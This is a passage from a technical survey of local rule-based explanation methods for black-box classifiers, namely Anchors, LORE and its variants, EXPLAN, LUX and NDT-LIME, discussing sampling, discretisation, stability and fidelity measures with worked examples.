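| Beam width $B$ | 10 | Less risk of missing a wide rule, but more queries |

The paper calls the precision threshold tau, but Alibi calls it `threshold` and uses `tau` for the tolerance. If an analyst follows the paper and sets `tau` to 0.95, the search will accept almost any candidate as the best of its round.

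The threshold $\tau$ has the most effect on which rule the reader sees. If $\tau$ were 0.7 for the lender, "income over 50" would pass on its own, with 75% coverage. If it were 0.6, the empty rule would pass, and the explanation would be that the model usually approves people like this. Empty anchors are typical of very imbalanced data. If a model refuses 97% of all altered applications, the empty rule is a valid anchor at $\tau = 0.95$ for any refused applicant. The tabular datasets in the 2018 paper were balanced versions, so empty anchors are less likely there than in ordinary use.

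Ribeiro and colleagues computed each anchor in their paper in a few seconds to a few minutes, but slower black boxes take longer. According to *MAnchors*, a single explanation can take several hours in some settings, mostly because of the sampling. To save time, *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) had to lower $\tau$ to 0.75 and allow only 200 samples per candidate. An explanation then took about 5 minutes for detectors based on the language model RoBERTa and 15 minutes for another detector, DetectGPT, compared with about 30 seconds and 7 minutes for LIME. With the lower $\tau$, a rule can be wrong for one in four altered texts and still count as an anchor.

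### Where the samples come from

The altered inputs look very different for tables, text and images.

For tabular data, overwriting the rule's features in a validation row breaks their relation to the rest of the row. This can produce odd applicants and distort the estimated precision. Suppose half of the lender's past applicants earn over 50, and 30% of them have debts of at most 50, compared with 90% of the other half. The model approves high earners only if their debts are at most 50, so the rule "if income is over 50, then approve" holds for 30% of real high earners. However, the sampler gives a high income to rows from both halves. Since 60% of all rows have debts of at most 50, it estimates the precision at 60%.

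The formal definition measures precision over draws from $D$ that satisfy the rule, which would give 30% here. Overwriting instead measures how often the model would approve if somebody changed an applicant's income and nothing else. That can be useful, but a loan officer assessing the next high earner needs the precision on real rows.

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) chose replacement words that also had the same part of speech as the originals, so the resulting sentences are grammatical but sometimes absurd. They used such sentences to explain a model that answers questions about a picture. For "What animal is featured in this picture?", the anchor was the word "What". The model still answered "dog" when the question was about a toenail in a flowchart.

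Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, examined the version of the official software available in February 2023 and found that, by default, it replaces each word outside the rule with the placeholder "UNK" with probability ½. It did not offer the method described in the original Anchors paper. Alibi offers both methods and a third, in which a language model fills the gaps. The model can fill all of them in one pass, choosing each word independently, or more slowly, one at a time, so that each new word fits the earlier ones. Two analysts who both report "an anchor with 95% precision" for the same review may therefore have tested it on quite different texts, so a reported precision should come with the name of the sampler.

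For an image, the software divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. It then covers the patches outside the rule with their average colour or with parts of another picture. In the 2018 paper, an image classifier still predicted "beagle" with over 90% confidence when the dog had no legs, was underwater or had a human body. These samples show how the classifier behaves, but Ribeiro and colleagues warn against using them to compare explanations across images.

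David, Keane and Noh (2019), in *GANchors*, object that a classifier's reaction to such collages may come from accidental interactions between the two pictures. They fill the covered area with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained to produce images that resemble real ones. Their method adjusts the network's input until the generated image roughly matches the patches in the rule, then pastes the original patches back on top. They compared running times on handwritten digits, with one test image per digit and three trials for each:

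| Way of covering the other patches | Minutes per explanation |
|---|---|
| Parts of another picture | 0.08 |
| Generated image, first version | 34.87 |
| Generated image, adjusted network layers | 4.46 |
| Generated image, with a network that supplies starting points | 1.62 |

Even the fastest version takes 20 times as long as a collage. David and colleagues also report that their anchors can be smaller and more precise, but precision depends on the samples, so this doesn't establish that the new rules are better. The reason to use generated images is that precision is then measured on inputs the classifier might receive in practice.

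### Cutting numbers into ranges

A condition such as "income is exactly 55" would cover almost nobody. Before the search starts, the software therefore divides each continuous feature into ranges, usually at quantiles of the training data, and treats the ranges as categories. The cut points come from the data, not the black box, so they can easily miss the values where the black box's output changes.

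The lender shows how much this matters. Assume that each condition names one range and that the cut points are quantiles of the neighbourhood.

| Cut points | Best rule on both features | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median only | Income at most 55 and debt at most 45 | 50% | 25% |
| Quartiles | Income 50 to 55 and debt 40 to 45 | 100% | 6% |
| At the model's own limits | Income over 50 and debt at most 50 | 100% | 56% |

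With one cut at the median, no rule can reach the threshold, because half of the applicants in the lowest income range are below the model's limit of 50. The software can no longer express the exact match that should always be available as a last resort. In such a case, Alibi returns the rule with the highest coverage, even though it falls short of the threshold. An analyst who doesn't check the reported precision may mistake this rule for an anchor.

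The quartiles happen to fall on the model's limits, and the rule is perfectly precise, but it covers only a ninth of the inputs it could. Software that can join neighbouring ranges would recover the full rule. Otherwise, the analyst can try several sets of cut points and keep the widest rule that meets the precision threshold. Lopardo and colleagues note two alternatives to fixed quantiles. In 2020, Delaunay, Galárraga and Largouët changed the method to cut where the classes separate. In 2022, Amoukou and Brunel proposed similar rules that need no cutting and also work when the output is a number.

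### Rules that are too specific

When an instance is close to the boundary between two outputs, almost any change to it can change the output, so a sufficient rule has to fix almost all of its features. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example from the *adult* dataset, where the task is to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000 a year. The model gave a married, white, male high-school graduate in a blue-collar job a 57% probability of earning more than that. His anchor had conditions on nine of the 12 features: country, capital loss, race, relationship, marital status, age range, sex, education and occupation. It left out only the type of employer, capital gain and working hours.

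Such a rule covers very few people. The reader learns little from it except that the instance is near a boundary. Ribeiro and colleagues say a linear explanation from LIME may be preferable here, although readers may still apply it too widely. They expect rules for very rare classes to have low coverage too.

The sampling method may have made this rule longer than necessary. Three of its conditions are that the person is a husband, married and male. In real data, a husband is nearly always recorded as married and male, but the sampler can change the relationship to "husband" in an unmarried woman's row without changing her sex or marital status. If the model uses those two features, the search has to add a condition for each. Before giving up on a long rule, the analyst can therefore remove conditions that others imply and measure the shorter rule's precision on real rows.

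A long anchor is more informative when the analyst knows why it is long. If the model's predicted probability for the instance is close to one half, the boundary is near, and a linear surrogate is worth trying. If the model is confident, the ranges may be in the wrong place, or the boundary may slant across many features, as in the earlier ten-feature model.

### What Anchors returns for simple text models

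If a model is simple, the important words are known in advance, so an explanation can be checked against them, which nobody can do for a large model. Lopardo and colleagues used this to work out mathematically what Anchors returns for text. They replaced the bandit search with an exhaustive one that examines every set of words in the document, keeps those whose precision reaches $\tau$, and selects the shortest, choosing the most precise if several tie. They minimise length instead of maximising coverage because the default software does, since coverage takes a lot of computation and the analyst may have no collection of documents to compute it on.

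Their models receive a text as a list of numbers, one per word. Each number is the word's count $m_j$ multiplied by a weight $v_j$, the inverse document frequency, which is larger for rarer words. The placeholder "UNK" is not in the vocabulary, so replacing a word with it has the same effect as deleting the word.

Exhaustive Anchors never includes a word that the model ignores, because a rule without that word is shorter and equally precise. The default software can include such words. In one test, "indie" appeared in four anchors for a model that didn't use it. Lopardo and colleagues suspect that the software's approximate search is the cause, since the exhaustive version can't make this mistake.

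The opposite error, leaving out a word that the model needs, happens even in the exhaustive version. Take a model that labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor consists of both words, as it should. Now suppose that "very" occurs $m$ times. The sampler deletes each occurrence separately with probability ½, so at least one survives with probability $1-2^{-m}$. This is also the precision of the rule "good" alone:

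| Occurrences of "very" | Precision of the rule "good" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 87.5% |
| 4 | 93.75% |
| 5 | 96.9% |

Once "very" occurs five or more times, "good" passes the threshold by itself, and "very" disappears from the explanation. This happened in most of 100 runs of the default software. Raising the threshold to $\tau=0.99$ only increases the number of occurrences needed to seven. LIME doesn't have this problem, because it deletes all occurrences of a word together.

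The shorter anchor is correct by Anchors' own definition. Its precision is 97% because nearly all the altered copies that contain "good" also contain "very", and the model labels those copies positive. But the rule fails for every other review that contains "good" without "very", and drawing more samples from the same distribution would not reveal this.

For a linear model, the result is more reassuring. The model labels a text positive if its score $\lambda_0+\sum_j\lambda_j v_j m_j$ is above zero. If the rule fixes $a_j$ of the $m_j$ occurrences of word $j$, and each of the others survives with probability ½, the score $S$ of an altered copy has

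$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\lambda_0+\tfrac12\sum_j\lambda_j v_j(m_j+a_j),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(S)=\tfrac14\sum_j\lambda_j^2v_j^2(m_j-a_j)$$

In a long text, $S$ is approximately normal, so the precision of the rule is about $\Phi\big(\mathbb{E}[S]/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(S)}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fixing one more occurrence of word $j$ raises the mean by $\lambda_jv_j/2$ and lowers the variance, so a word with a large positive $\lambda_jv_j$ helps most. Lopardo and colleagues prove that, under a condition on $\lambda_0$, a search using this approximate precision adds words in decreasing order of $\lambda_jv_j$ until the rule reaches the required precision, and never adds a word that counts against the output.

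The proof covers long texts better than short ones. The bound on the approximation error is at least $7.15/\sqrt d$ for a text with $d$ distinct words, so below about 50 distinct words it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. One dataset in the experiments consists of restaurant reviews with an average of 11 words. For short texts, the support comes from experiments, in which the approximation fit well.

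Lopardo and colleagues also tested the prediction on the default software. They compared each anchor with the same number of top-ranked words, using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words in both sets divided by the number in either. Neural networks have no fixed weight $\lambda_j$ for each word, so they used the slope of the output with respect to word $j$ instead.

| Model and reviews | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
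|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, all positive reviews | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Logistic regression, model's confidence under 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 10-layer network, all positive reviews | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10-layer network, model's confidence under 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Lopardo and colleagues take these figures as confirmation, which is fair for the uncertain cases. But a similarity of 0.32 means that only about half of the words in an anchor were among those the theory predicts. They explain that when the model is confident, many short rules pass, and the default software returns one of them more or less at random. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), their shorter account of the linear case, adds that the software is not designed to output the best anchor. A word missing from an anchor may therefore be as important as one in it. Running the search several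 times shows whether this is happening.

### Language models

Anchors is harder to use with large language models because its search can send thousands of altered prompts. The models are slow, and each query to a commercial one costs money. *MAnchors* reduces the number of queries by reusing rules from earlier explanations, an approach that fits under the later discussion of combining rules. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, it needed 87% fewer samples than the original search and ran 8.74 times as fast.

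Language models can also supply better samples. *LIME-LLM* (2026) uses one to rewrite the masked parts of a text so that it stays fluent, producing one rewritten text for each choice of words to mask. It reports scores 34–135% higher than standard LIME's on ROC-AUC, a measure of how well a method ranks items. Its explanations are still linear, so the result doesn't show whether fluent samples would also improve anchors.

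Some recent work changes the features instead of the sampler. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system retrieves documents relevant to a question and gives them to the language model along with the question. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues compute rules about which of these documents are present in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025). In their example, a clinic's system retrieves three documents about Long COVID and recommends calcium supplements, an ineffective treatment. The rule is that the system recommends an ineffective treatment whenever the second document is included.

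Unlike an anchor, such a rule has to hold without exception. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the set of retrieved documents, $\mathbf{c}$ the rest of the prompt, $M$ the language model, and $O$ a test that returns 1 if the output has the property in question. A set of documents $\mathbf{s}'$ forms a valid rule if

$$O\big(M(\mathbf{t},\mathbf{c})\big)=1\quad\text{for every }\mathbf{t}\text{ with }\mathbf{s}'\subseteq\mathbf{t}\subseteq\mathbf{s}$$

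With three documents, checking a rule about the second one takes only four queries: that document alone, with the first, with the third, and with both. A full search over $n$ documents can take $2^n$ queries, but Rorseth and colleagues avoid many of them. If the output lacks the property for some combination of documents, every rule that mentions only documents from that combination is false, and the search can skip those rules.

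This certainty is possible because the rule covers a small set of inputs: one question and subsets of the documents retrieved for it. A sentence such as "whenever this document is included, the model recommends an unsafe treatment" makes the rule sound much more general than it is, since the same document could appear with others that the search never tried. If the user lets another language model decide whether an output has the property, as in the clinic example, the rule also depends on that model's judgement.

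Exact rules also need a model that gives the same answer each time. *RUBEN* (2026), which looks for the smallest valid rules of this kind, notes that random variation in the model or the judge can make the rules differ between runs. With five documents, a rule about one of them requires 16 combinations to succeed. If each succeeds 99% of the time, the search will confirm the rule in only about 85% of runs. Rorseth and colleagues leave open accepting rules above a minimum confidence level, as Anchors does. For a model whose answers vary, the analyst would then repeat each combination and report the share of runs in which the rule held.

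## Reading rules off a local decision tree

A refused applicant may also want to know what would have led to approval, which anchors don't show. LORE, Guidotti and colleagues' method, fits one decision tree near the instance and extracts both the rule for the refusal and the counterfactual rules from it.

### Searching for neighbours on both sides

The tree can only separate the two outputs if the sample contains enough of each. When the instance is far from the decision boundary, most random changes to it don't change the output. LORE therefore runs two searches, one for 500 nearby inputs with the same output as the instance and one for 500 nearby inputs with a different output.

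Each search uses a genetic algorithm, which imitates evolution. It keeps the fittest candidates from a population, recombines them, alters some at random and repeats. For an instance $x$ and a candidate $z$, the fitness functions of the two searches are

$$\mathrm{fit}_{=}(z)=\mathbf{1}_{f(z)=f(x)}+\big(1-d(x,z)\big)-\mathbf{1}_{z=x}$$

$$\mathrm{fit}_{\neq}(z)=\mathbf{1}_{f(z)\neq f(x)}+\big(1-d(x,z)\big)-\mathbf{1}_{z=x}$$

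Each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise, and the distance $d$ lies between 0 and 1. The output affects the score more than the distance does. In the search for different outputs, for example, a candidate at distance 0.6 that reverses the output scores 1.4, while one at distance 0.1 that does not scores 0.9. The last term stops the first search from filling up with copies of the instance.

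The distance has to handle categories as well as numbers. If $h$ of the $m$ features are categorical,

$$d(x,z)=\frac{h}{m}\,\mathrm{SM}(x,z)+\frac{m-h}{m}\,\mathrm{NE}(x,z)$$

where SM is the share of categorical features on which $x$ and $z$ differ, and NE is a normalised Euclidean distance over the numerical ones. Each change of category therefore adds $1/m$, while a small change to a number adds very little. With three features (age, job and income), a new job costs a third of the whole scale. If a new job and a slightly higher income would both reverse the output, the search prefers the higher income. Guidotti and colleagues also tried two other distances on the *german* credit data and found no considerable difference in the results.

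Each search starts with 500 copies of the instance. In every generation, the algorithm selects the fittest candidates, swaps the values of two features between some pairs (crossover), and replaces some values with random draws from the feature's distribution (mutation). Crossover changes nothing at first, because all the candidates are identical, so the first new inputs come from mutation. Fitness levelled off after about ten generations on the *german* data, and LORE stops there. If every candidate in every generation goes to the black box, one explanation takes about 10,000 queries.

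In a two-feature example with a random forest as the black box, the resulting sample was denser near the decision boundary than a uniform sample. A tree needs data there to place its splits correctly.

### From the tree to the rules

LORE uses C4.5, a standard algorithm, to train a decision tree on the neighbours and the black box's outputs for them. C4.5 chooses the cut points for numerical features while it builds the tree, so the analyst doesn't need to divide incomes into ranges beforehand, which Anchors requires. The cuts can also fall where the black box's output changes.

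In the paper's example, the black box denies a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. Following the applicant's path from the root of the tree to a leaf gives the rule "if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900, then deny."

For the counterfactual rules, LORE collects every path that ends in the opposite output and counts the conditions that the instance violates. Four paths in the example lead to a loan:

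| Path to "grant" | Violated conditions | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income over 900 | Income | 1 |
| Age over 17 and at most 25, other job | Job | 1 |
| Age over 25, income at most 1,500, other job | Age and job | 2 |
| Age over 25, income over 1,500 | Age and income | 2 |

LORE returns the paths with the lowest count, which are the first two here. (The paper prints "deny" as the outcome of both rules, but it must be "grant".) LORE can also turn each rule into a specific example by changing only the features that don't meet its conditions, and only as far as needed. The applicant would get the loan with an income slightly above 900, or with the same income and another job.

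The count doesn't reflect the size of a change. A condition of "income over 90,000" would also count as one violation, even though meeting it would require a large change. An analyst who cares about effort needs to rank the paths by a distance or cost function instead.

A more serious problem is that the counterfactual rules describe the tree, which is less reliable on the other side of the decision boundary. When Guidotti and colleagues built counterfactual instances from the rules and tested them on the black box, it agreed with the tree on only 59% of them, averaged over all datasets and black boxes. An applicant who followed such a rule could easily be refused again. Checking each counterfactual instance takes only one query to the black box, so there is little reason to skip it.

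### Different rules from different runs

Because the neighbours are random, a second run on the same instance produces a different sample and may produce a different rule. Decision trees make this worse because a few changed data points can alter the split at the root, which changes every split below it. An applicant could therefore receive two different reasons for the same refusal and have grounds to doubt both.

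In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues explained each instance ten times and compared the sets of features in the ten rules by Jaccard similarity, on which identical sets score 1. The black boxes below are support vector machines (SVMs), which separate classes with the widest possible margin, and neural networks:

| Black box and dataset | LORE | Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, *german* | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| SVM, *compas* | 0.71 | 0.70 |
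| SVM, *adult* | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Neural network, *german* | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Neural network, *compas* | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Neural network, *adult* | 0.81 | 0.65 |

LORE did better every time, but its lead ranged from almost nothing on *compas* to very large on *german*.

A later test on the *german* data produced the opposite ranking. *EXPLAN*, by Rasouli and Yu, ran each method five times per instance and found Anchors more stable than LORE for all three black boxes. With a neural network as the black box, Anchors scored 0.88 and LORE 0.78. On *adult*, LORE was ahead for two of the three black boxes, and on *compas* the methods were nearly level.

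The results may differ partly because Rasouli and Yu compared whole conditions instead of features. Anchors fixes its ranges before the search, so two anchors that use income will often have the same range, while LORE's cut points change with each sample. But comparing whole conditions should have made LORE's scores lower than in 2018, and for neural networks on *german* both methods scored higher. Differences in how the black boxes were trained, the instances or the software must also have mattered. The two experiments do not establish which method is more stable.

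Comparing features alone can also hide important differences. Suppose three runs produce rules that require an income of at most 880, 900 and 990. The Jaccard similarity of their features is 1, but only the third rule applies to somebody who earns 950.

### Averaging several trees

In *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2022) proposed a remedy that relies on averages varying less than single results. Their method, LORE_sa (for "stable and actionable"), generates five neighbourhoods instead of one and fits a tree to each.

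LORE_sa merges its five trees into one so that a rule can be read from a single path. Bagging, the usual way to combine trees, lets them vote on each input, which makes predictions more stable but leaves five separate trees. Merging combines the regions that the trees mark out, keeps the label that the five trees together assign to each input, and removes splits that no longer affect the label. If the merged tree disagrees with the black box on the instance being explained, LORE_sa starts again, so its rules always explain the output that the black box gave. This happened in 0.4% of cases.

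The searches also changed. Where the black box returns probabilities, LORE_sa uses them to give partial credit for moving towards the other output. The search for different outputs now minimises

$$d(x,z)+1-l\big(p(x),p(z)\big)$$

where $p$ is the vector of probabilities for the possible outputs and $l$ is the cosine distance between two such vectors. Taken literally, this formula can favour the wrong candidates. Say the black box refuses the instance with a probability of 0.9. A neighbour at distance 0.05 that it still refuses, with a probability of 0.6, scores about 0.938. A neighbour at distance 0.3 that it approves, with the same probability of 0.6, scores about 0.943 and loses. Under the 2018 formula, the approved neighbour would have won easily. Guidotti and colleagues describe the final sample as balanced between the outputs, but the formula alone does not ensure this, so an analyst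 should count them.

Two measures of instability appear in the paper. Each treats an explanation $e$ as a list of ones and zeros that marks which features it uses. The first compares explanations of the same instance from five runs, and the second compares the instance with its five nearest neighbours in the real data:

$$\max_{i,j}\ \lVert e_i-e_j\rVert_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{i}\ \frac{\lVert e_i-e\rVert_2}{\lVert x_i-x\rVert_2}$$

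Lower values are better. The two columns below use different scales, so only figures in the same column can be compared:

| Method | Same instance, repeated runs | Nearby instances |
|---|---|---|
| LORE_sa | 0.107 | 0.073 |
| LORE | 0.259 | 0.123 |
| Anchors | 0.651 | 0.174 |
| LIME | 0.159 | 0.787 |
| SHAP | 0.017 | 0.608 |

SHAP is a method from game theory that gives each feature a weight for its contribution to the output. Its low score in the first column is partly due to the set-up, in which SHAP compared every instance with one fixed reference point. Among the rule-based methods in the table, LORE_sa was the most stable on both measures, and its instability between runs was less than half of LORE's.

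Merging the trees probably contributed little to this, and drawing five neighbourhoods seems to matter more. Guidotti and colleagues also tested a version that pools the five neighbourhoods, labels them with their own trees, and trains one new tree on the result. Its instability between runs was also 0.107, and its figure for nearby instances was only slightly worse, at 0.083.

The merged tree's rules were also less precise than LORE's, with a precision of 77% in the neighbourhood compared with 99%, though they covered more of it (74% on average, compared with 49%). The pooled version kept a precision above 99%. The merged tree's coverage and precision are hard to reconcile with its reported fidelity of 99%. A rule that covers 74% of a sample and is wrong for 23% of those inputs is wrong for about 17% of the sample, and the tree it comes from makes the same errors. Some of the figures must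 come from different sets of inputs, or one of them is mistaken. Until somebody resolves this, the pooled version looks like the safer choice for an analyst who wants stable rules.

LORE_sa also needs a lot of computation. It generates five neighbourhoods, each with two searches of 500 candidates over 20 generations, which takes about 100,000 queries. An explanation took more than five minutes on average across the experiments. Generating neighbours took over 90% of that time, but the ten searches could run in parallel.

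### Advice that a person can follow

A counterfactual rule can be true even if the person it concerns can't act on it. On *compas*, a dataset about the risk of reoffending, one explanation of a "high risk" output for a Black defendant was that the risk would be low if he were white. A judge who wants to check the system would still find this very informative.

LORE_sa lets the user state which features cannot change and which can only rise or only fall. It discards every counterfactual path that breaks these constraints. In the 2022 version of the loan example, the tree splits on sex instead of job, so the two closest ways to get the loan are to earn more than 900 or to be female. If the user specifies that sex cannot change, only the income option remains.

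Constraining which features can change leaves fewer counterfactual rules, and those rules require more changes. On the *adult* dataset, Guidotti and colleagues held age, race, sex, native country and marital status fixed. The average number of counterfactual rules per instance fell from 2.9 to 1.8, and the average number of changes per rule rose from 1.3 to 2.2.

The user has to think of every constraint, because the tree contains no information about which changes are possible. In another *compas* example, Guidotti and colleagues fixed a defendant's age, race and sex. The remaining advice was to have fewer prior arrests or a longer gap between screening and arrest, which the defendant can't change either.

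The formal test is also too strict for numeric features, because it requires a rule's conditions to imply the constraints on any feature the rule mentions. Suppose the user fixes the applicant's age at 22. The advice to earn more than 900 comes with the condition "age at most 25", which the applicant already meets. But an age of at most 25 does not imply an age of exactly 22, so the rule would fail the test. A better test is whether the rule's conditions and the constraints can all be true together.

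Each path in a decision tree is a list of constraints, so a constraint solver can answer questions about the tree. ReasonX, which State, Ruggieri and Turini introduced in 2023, lets users pose such queries. With the tree for the 22-year-old clerk, a user could fix age and job and ask for the lowest income that leads to a loan, which is just over 900. A query can also leave a value such as income open. For a 30-year-old in another job, a solver would find that income makes no difference, because both paths for people over 25 lead to a loan. LORE's search would not show this, because it starts from one complete instance and keeps only the paths with the fewest violated conditions.

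### Changing the neighbourhood or the tree

Several later methods keep the local tree but replace one of the steps. EXPLAN replaces the genetic search, which Rasouli and Yu argue produces neighbours that are too similar to one another because it rewards closeness. EXPLAN draws 3,000 inputs from the distribution of the training data and fits a random forest to the black box's outputs on them. It then uses the forest to calculate how much each feature contributes to each output. If a drawn input and the instance have different values for a feature, but the feature contributes the same amount to both outputs, EXPLAN replaces the drawn input's value with the instance's. This brings the sample closer to the instance while keeping the differences that change a feature's contribution.

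EXPLAN next removes inputs far from the instance. For each output, it splits the sample into two clusters, keeps the one nearer the instance, and repeats this while at least 250 inputs remain. Finally, it adds inputs for the rarer output by interpolating between existing ones, and fits a tree.

To test their objection to LORE, Rasouli and Yu measured how unevenly the features vary within a neighbourhood. A high score means that a few features account for most of the variation. On *german*, LORE scored about 2.3, while EXPLAN and Anchors both scored about 0.5. This fits LORE's design, since its searches start from copies of the instance and penalise every change.

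A tree cannot split on a feature that has the same value throughout the sample. If a feature is missing from a LORE rule, the black box may not use it, or the search may never have changed it. LORE's rules were the shortest in this experiment, with 1.8 conditions on average against 2.4 for Anchors and 3.1 for EXPLAN, perhaps partly because the search left some features unchanged. To check, the analyst can vary the missing features while keeping the rule's conditions true, and see whether the black box's output changes.

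*Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* criticises the use of generated neighbours more generally. It shows trees from LORE and EXPLAN with "phantom branches", which no real input reaches. A counterfactual rule from such a branch may describe an applicant who could not exist. LUX therefore builds the neighbourhood mainly from real data. It takes the nearest inputs with each output, adds inputs from around the boundary, and includes any dense cluster that overlaps with these. It generates new inputs only where the black box is unsure, and moves them in the direction of falling SHAP values, which should lead towards the boundary. Unlike LORE, LUX requires a dataset, so it is of little use to someone who can only query the black box.

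LUX also changes how the tree chooses its splits. An ordinary tree takes the split with the highest information gain, which measures how much better the split separates the outputs. LUX multiplies the gain by the feature's average importance according to SHAP. If debt has a gain of 0.30 and an importance of 0.2, and income has a gain of 0.25 and an importance of 0.3, an ordinary tree splits on debt but LUX splits on income. The rules then agree better with SHAP, which LUX presents as an advantage. But this agreement is built in, so it isn't independent evidence that either explanation is right.

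LUX's trees can also contain slanted splits on two features, such as "income exceeds debt by more than 10". One slanted split can replace many single-feature conditions that approximate the same boundary in steps. LUX limits these splits to two features so that it can plot each one. The earlier model that adds up ten features would still need many conditions.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, keep LIME's way of sampling and soften the tree itself. Their method, NDT-LIME, fits an ordinary tree to weighted samples and rewrites it as a small neural network, with one unit for each split and one for each leaf. For a split at the value $\alpha$, an ordinary tree gives $+1$ above the cut and $-1$ below it. NDT-LIME replaces this jump with a smooth curve:

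$$\tanh\big(\gamma\,(x_j-\alpha)\big)$$

A large $\gamma$ makes the curve almost as sharp as the original cut, and a small one makes it gradual. Training then adjusts the splits and leaves together to bring the network's output closer to the black box's, whereas ordinary tree-building sets the splits one at a time and doesn't change them later.

Softening raised fidelity above that of a plain tree on all eight datasets, but it makes any rule read from the surrogate a less accurate description of it. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos argue that one can still follow an instance from root to leaf, though in a soft tree every leaf contributes to the output to some degree. The experiments set $\gamma$ to 1. With features scaled between 0 and 1, a value 0.2 above the cut then gives about 0.2 instead of 1, so before training the split hardly acts as a split. A rule along the strongest path only approximates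 the surrogate, which itself approximates the black box.

The experiments don't show whether these rules are stable, because the stability scores compare vectors of feature importance rather than the rules themselves. By that measure, NDT-LIME was less stable than a plain tree on six of the eight datasets. Most of the differences were small, but on images of handwritten digits NDT-LIME scored 0.82 and the plain tree 0.96. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos suggest that some variation may help to find better explanations. That may suit a researcher who runs the method many times, but an applicant receives only one explanation. They also prove that the soft tree's explanations change smoothly with the input, but the proof holds for a fixed surrogate, and LIME fits a new one for each instance.

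### A tree or an anchor

The main reasons to choose a tree are that it gives counterfactual rules and needs no ranges set in advance. Once the tree is built, answering further questions about it requires no more queries to the black box, except to check the answers.

An anchor is the better choice for supporting the claim that "whoever meets these conditions gets this output", because its statistical guarantee covers that claim for the perturbation distribution. A rule from a tree still needs testing on the black box. Anchors may also need fewer queries. Rasouli and Yu counted about 3,600 samples per anchor and about 1,000 for LORE, but the LORE figure matches the size of its final neighbourhood, so it seems to leave out the earlier generations. In their experiments, an anchor took 0.45 seconds and a LORE rule took 5.5. Anchors can also be slower, averaging 102 seconds for an SVM on *adult*,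 compared with 62 for LORE_sa.

Anchors also searches for short rules, while a path through a tree can contain unnecessary conditions. For example, the rule for the clerk's refusal requires an age of at most 25, a job as a clerk and an income of at most 900. But every path to a loan requires either another job or an income above 900, so a clerk who earns 900 or less is refused at any age. The age condition appears only because the tree happened to split on age first. It is misleading because it suggests that the applicant's youth was part of the reason for the refusal and that waiting until 26 might help.

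Guidotti and colleagues knew that a path can contain unnecessary conditions, but did not pursue this because their rules were already short. An analyst can remove these conditions without querying the black box, by dropping each condition in turn and checking whether the remaining ones still rule out every path to the opposite output. If they do, the analyst can leave the condition out. The shorter rule covers more inputs, including some that the neighbourhood may have sampled thinly, so the analyst needs to measure its precision on the black box again.

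## Measuring how faithfully the rules match the model

A rule taken from a local tree describes the black box only as well as the tree imitates it. Researchers measure this agreement in several ways, and the results can differ widely. In their 2018 experiments with LORE, Guidotti and colleagues found an agreement of 0.993 by one measure and 0.588 by another.

### What the measures count

Guidotti and colleagues used five measures, which differ in the inputs on which they compare the tree with the black box:

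| Measure | Inputs compared |
|---|---|
| Hit | The instance itself |
| Fidelity | All the neighbours that trained the tree |
| Rule fidelity ("l-fidelity") | The neighbours that satisfy the rule |
| Counterfactual fidelity ("cl-fidelity") | The neighbours that satisfy a counterfactual rule |
| Counterfactual hit ("c-hit") | A changed version of the instance, built from a counterfactual rule |

The two hits are plain agreement, 1 or 0 for each instance, averaged over the test set. The three fidelities use the F1 score:

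$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here one output counts as the output of interest. $TP$ is the number of inputs for which both the tree and the black box produce that output, $FP$ the number for which only the tree does, and $FN$ the number for which only the black box does. The formula omits inputs for which both produce the other output, so the score depends on how common the output of interest is.

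This matters for one of LORE's main results, that local trees beat a single global one. For the global tree, Guidotti and colleagues trained on the black box's outputs for the whole test set and used the same tree to explain every instance:

| Dataset and tree | Hit | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| *compas*, local | 0.942 | 0.992 |
| *compas*, global | 0.902 | 0.935 |
| *german*, local | 0.925 | 0.988 |
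| *german*, global | 0.880 | 0.571 |

The global tree's hit and fidelity cover the same inputs, because its training set is the test set. Yet on *german* its hit is 0.880 and its fidelity is 0.571. Both figures would result if, among the 200 applicants in the test set, the tree and the black box both predicted the rarer output for 16, both predicted the more common one for 160, and disagreed on 24. They would agree on 176 of 200, or 88%, but F1 for the rarer output would be 32/56, or 57%. F1 for the more common output would be 93%.

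LORE aims for equal numbers of both outputs in its neighbourhoods, which keeps F1 close to plain agreement. Most of the 42-point lead in fidelity on *german* therefore seems to come from the measure. The 4.5-point lead in hit may understate the advantage of local trees, because the global tree was trained on the instances it explained. The local trees were also shallower, with about five levels, while the global tree had 12 on *compas* and six on *german*.

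Rule fidelity can be calculated from the rule's precision. The tree gives the same output to every neighbour that satisfies the rule, so the share of these neighbours on which the tree and the model agree is the precision $p$. If the rule's output is the output of interest, F1 is $2p/(1+p)$, which is higher. A precision of 90% then becomes a rule fidelity of 94.7%. Reporting the precision is simpler and harder to misread.

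### Testing a tree on its own training data

LORE's fidelity of 0.993 was measured on the same neighbours used to train the tree, so memorisation may have inflated it. The trees are too shallow to memorise 1,000 arbitrary outputs, but the training score doesn't measure how much lower fidelity would be on fresh neighbours.

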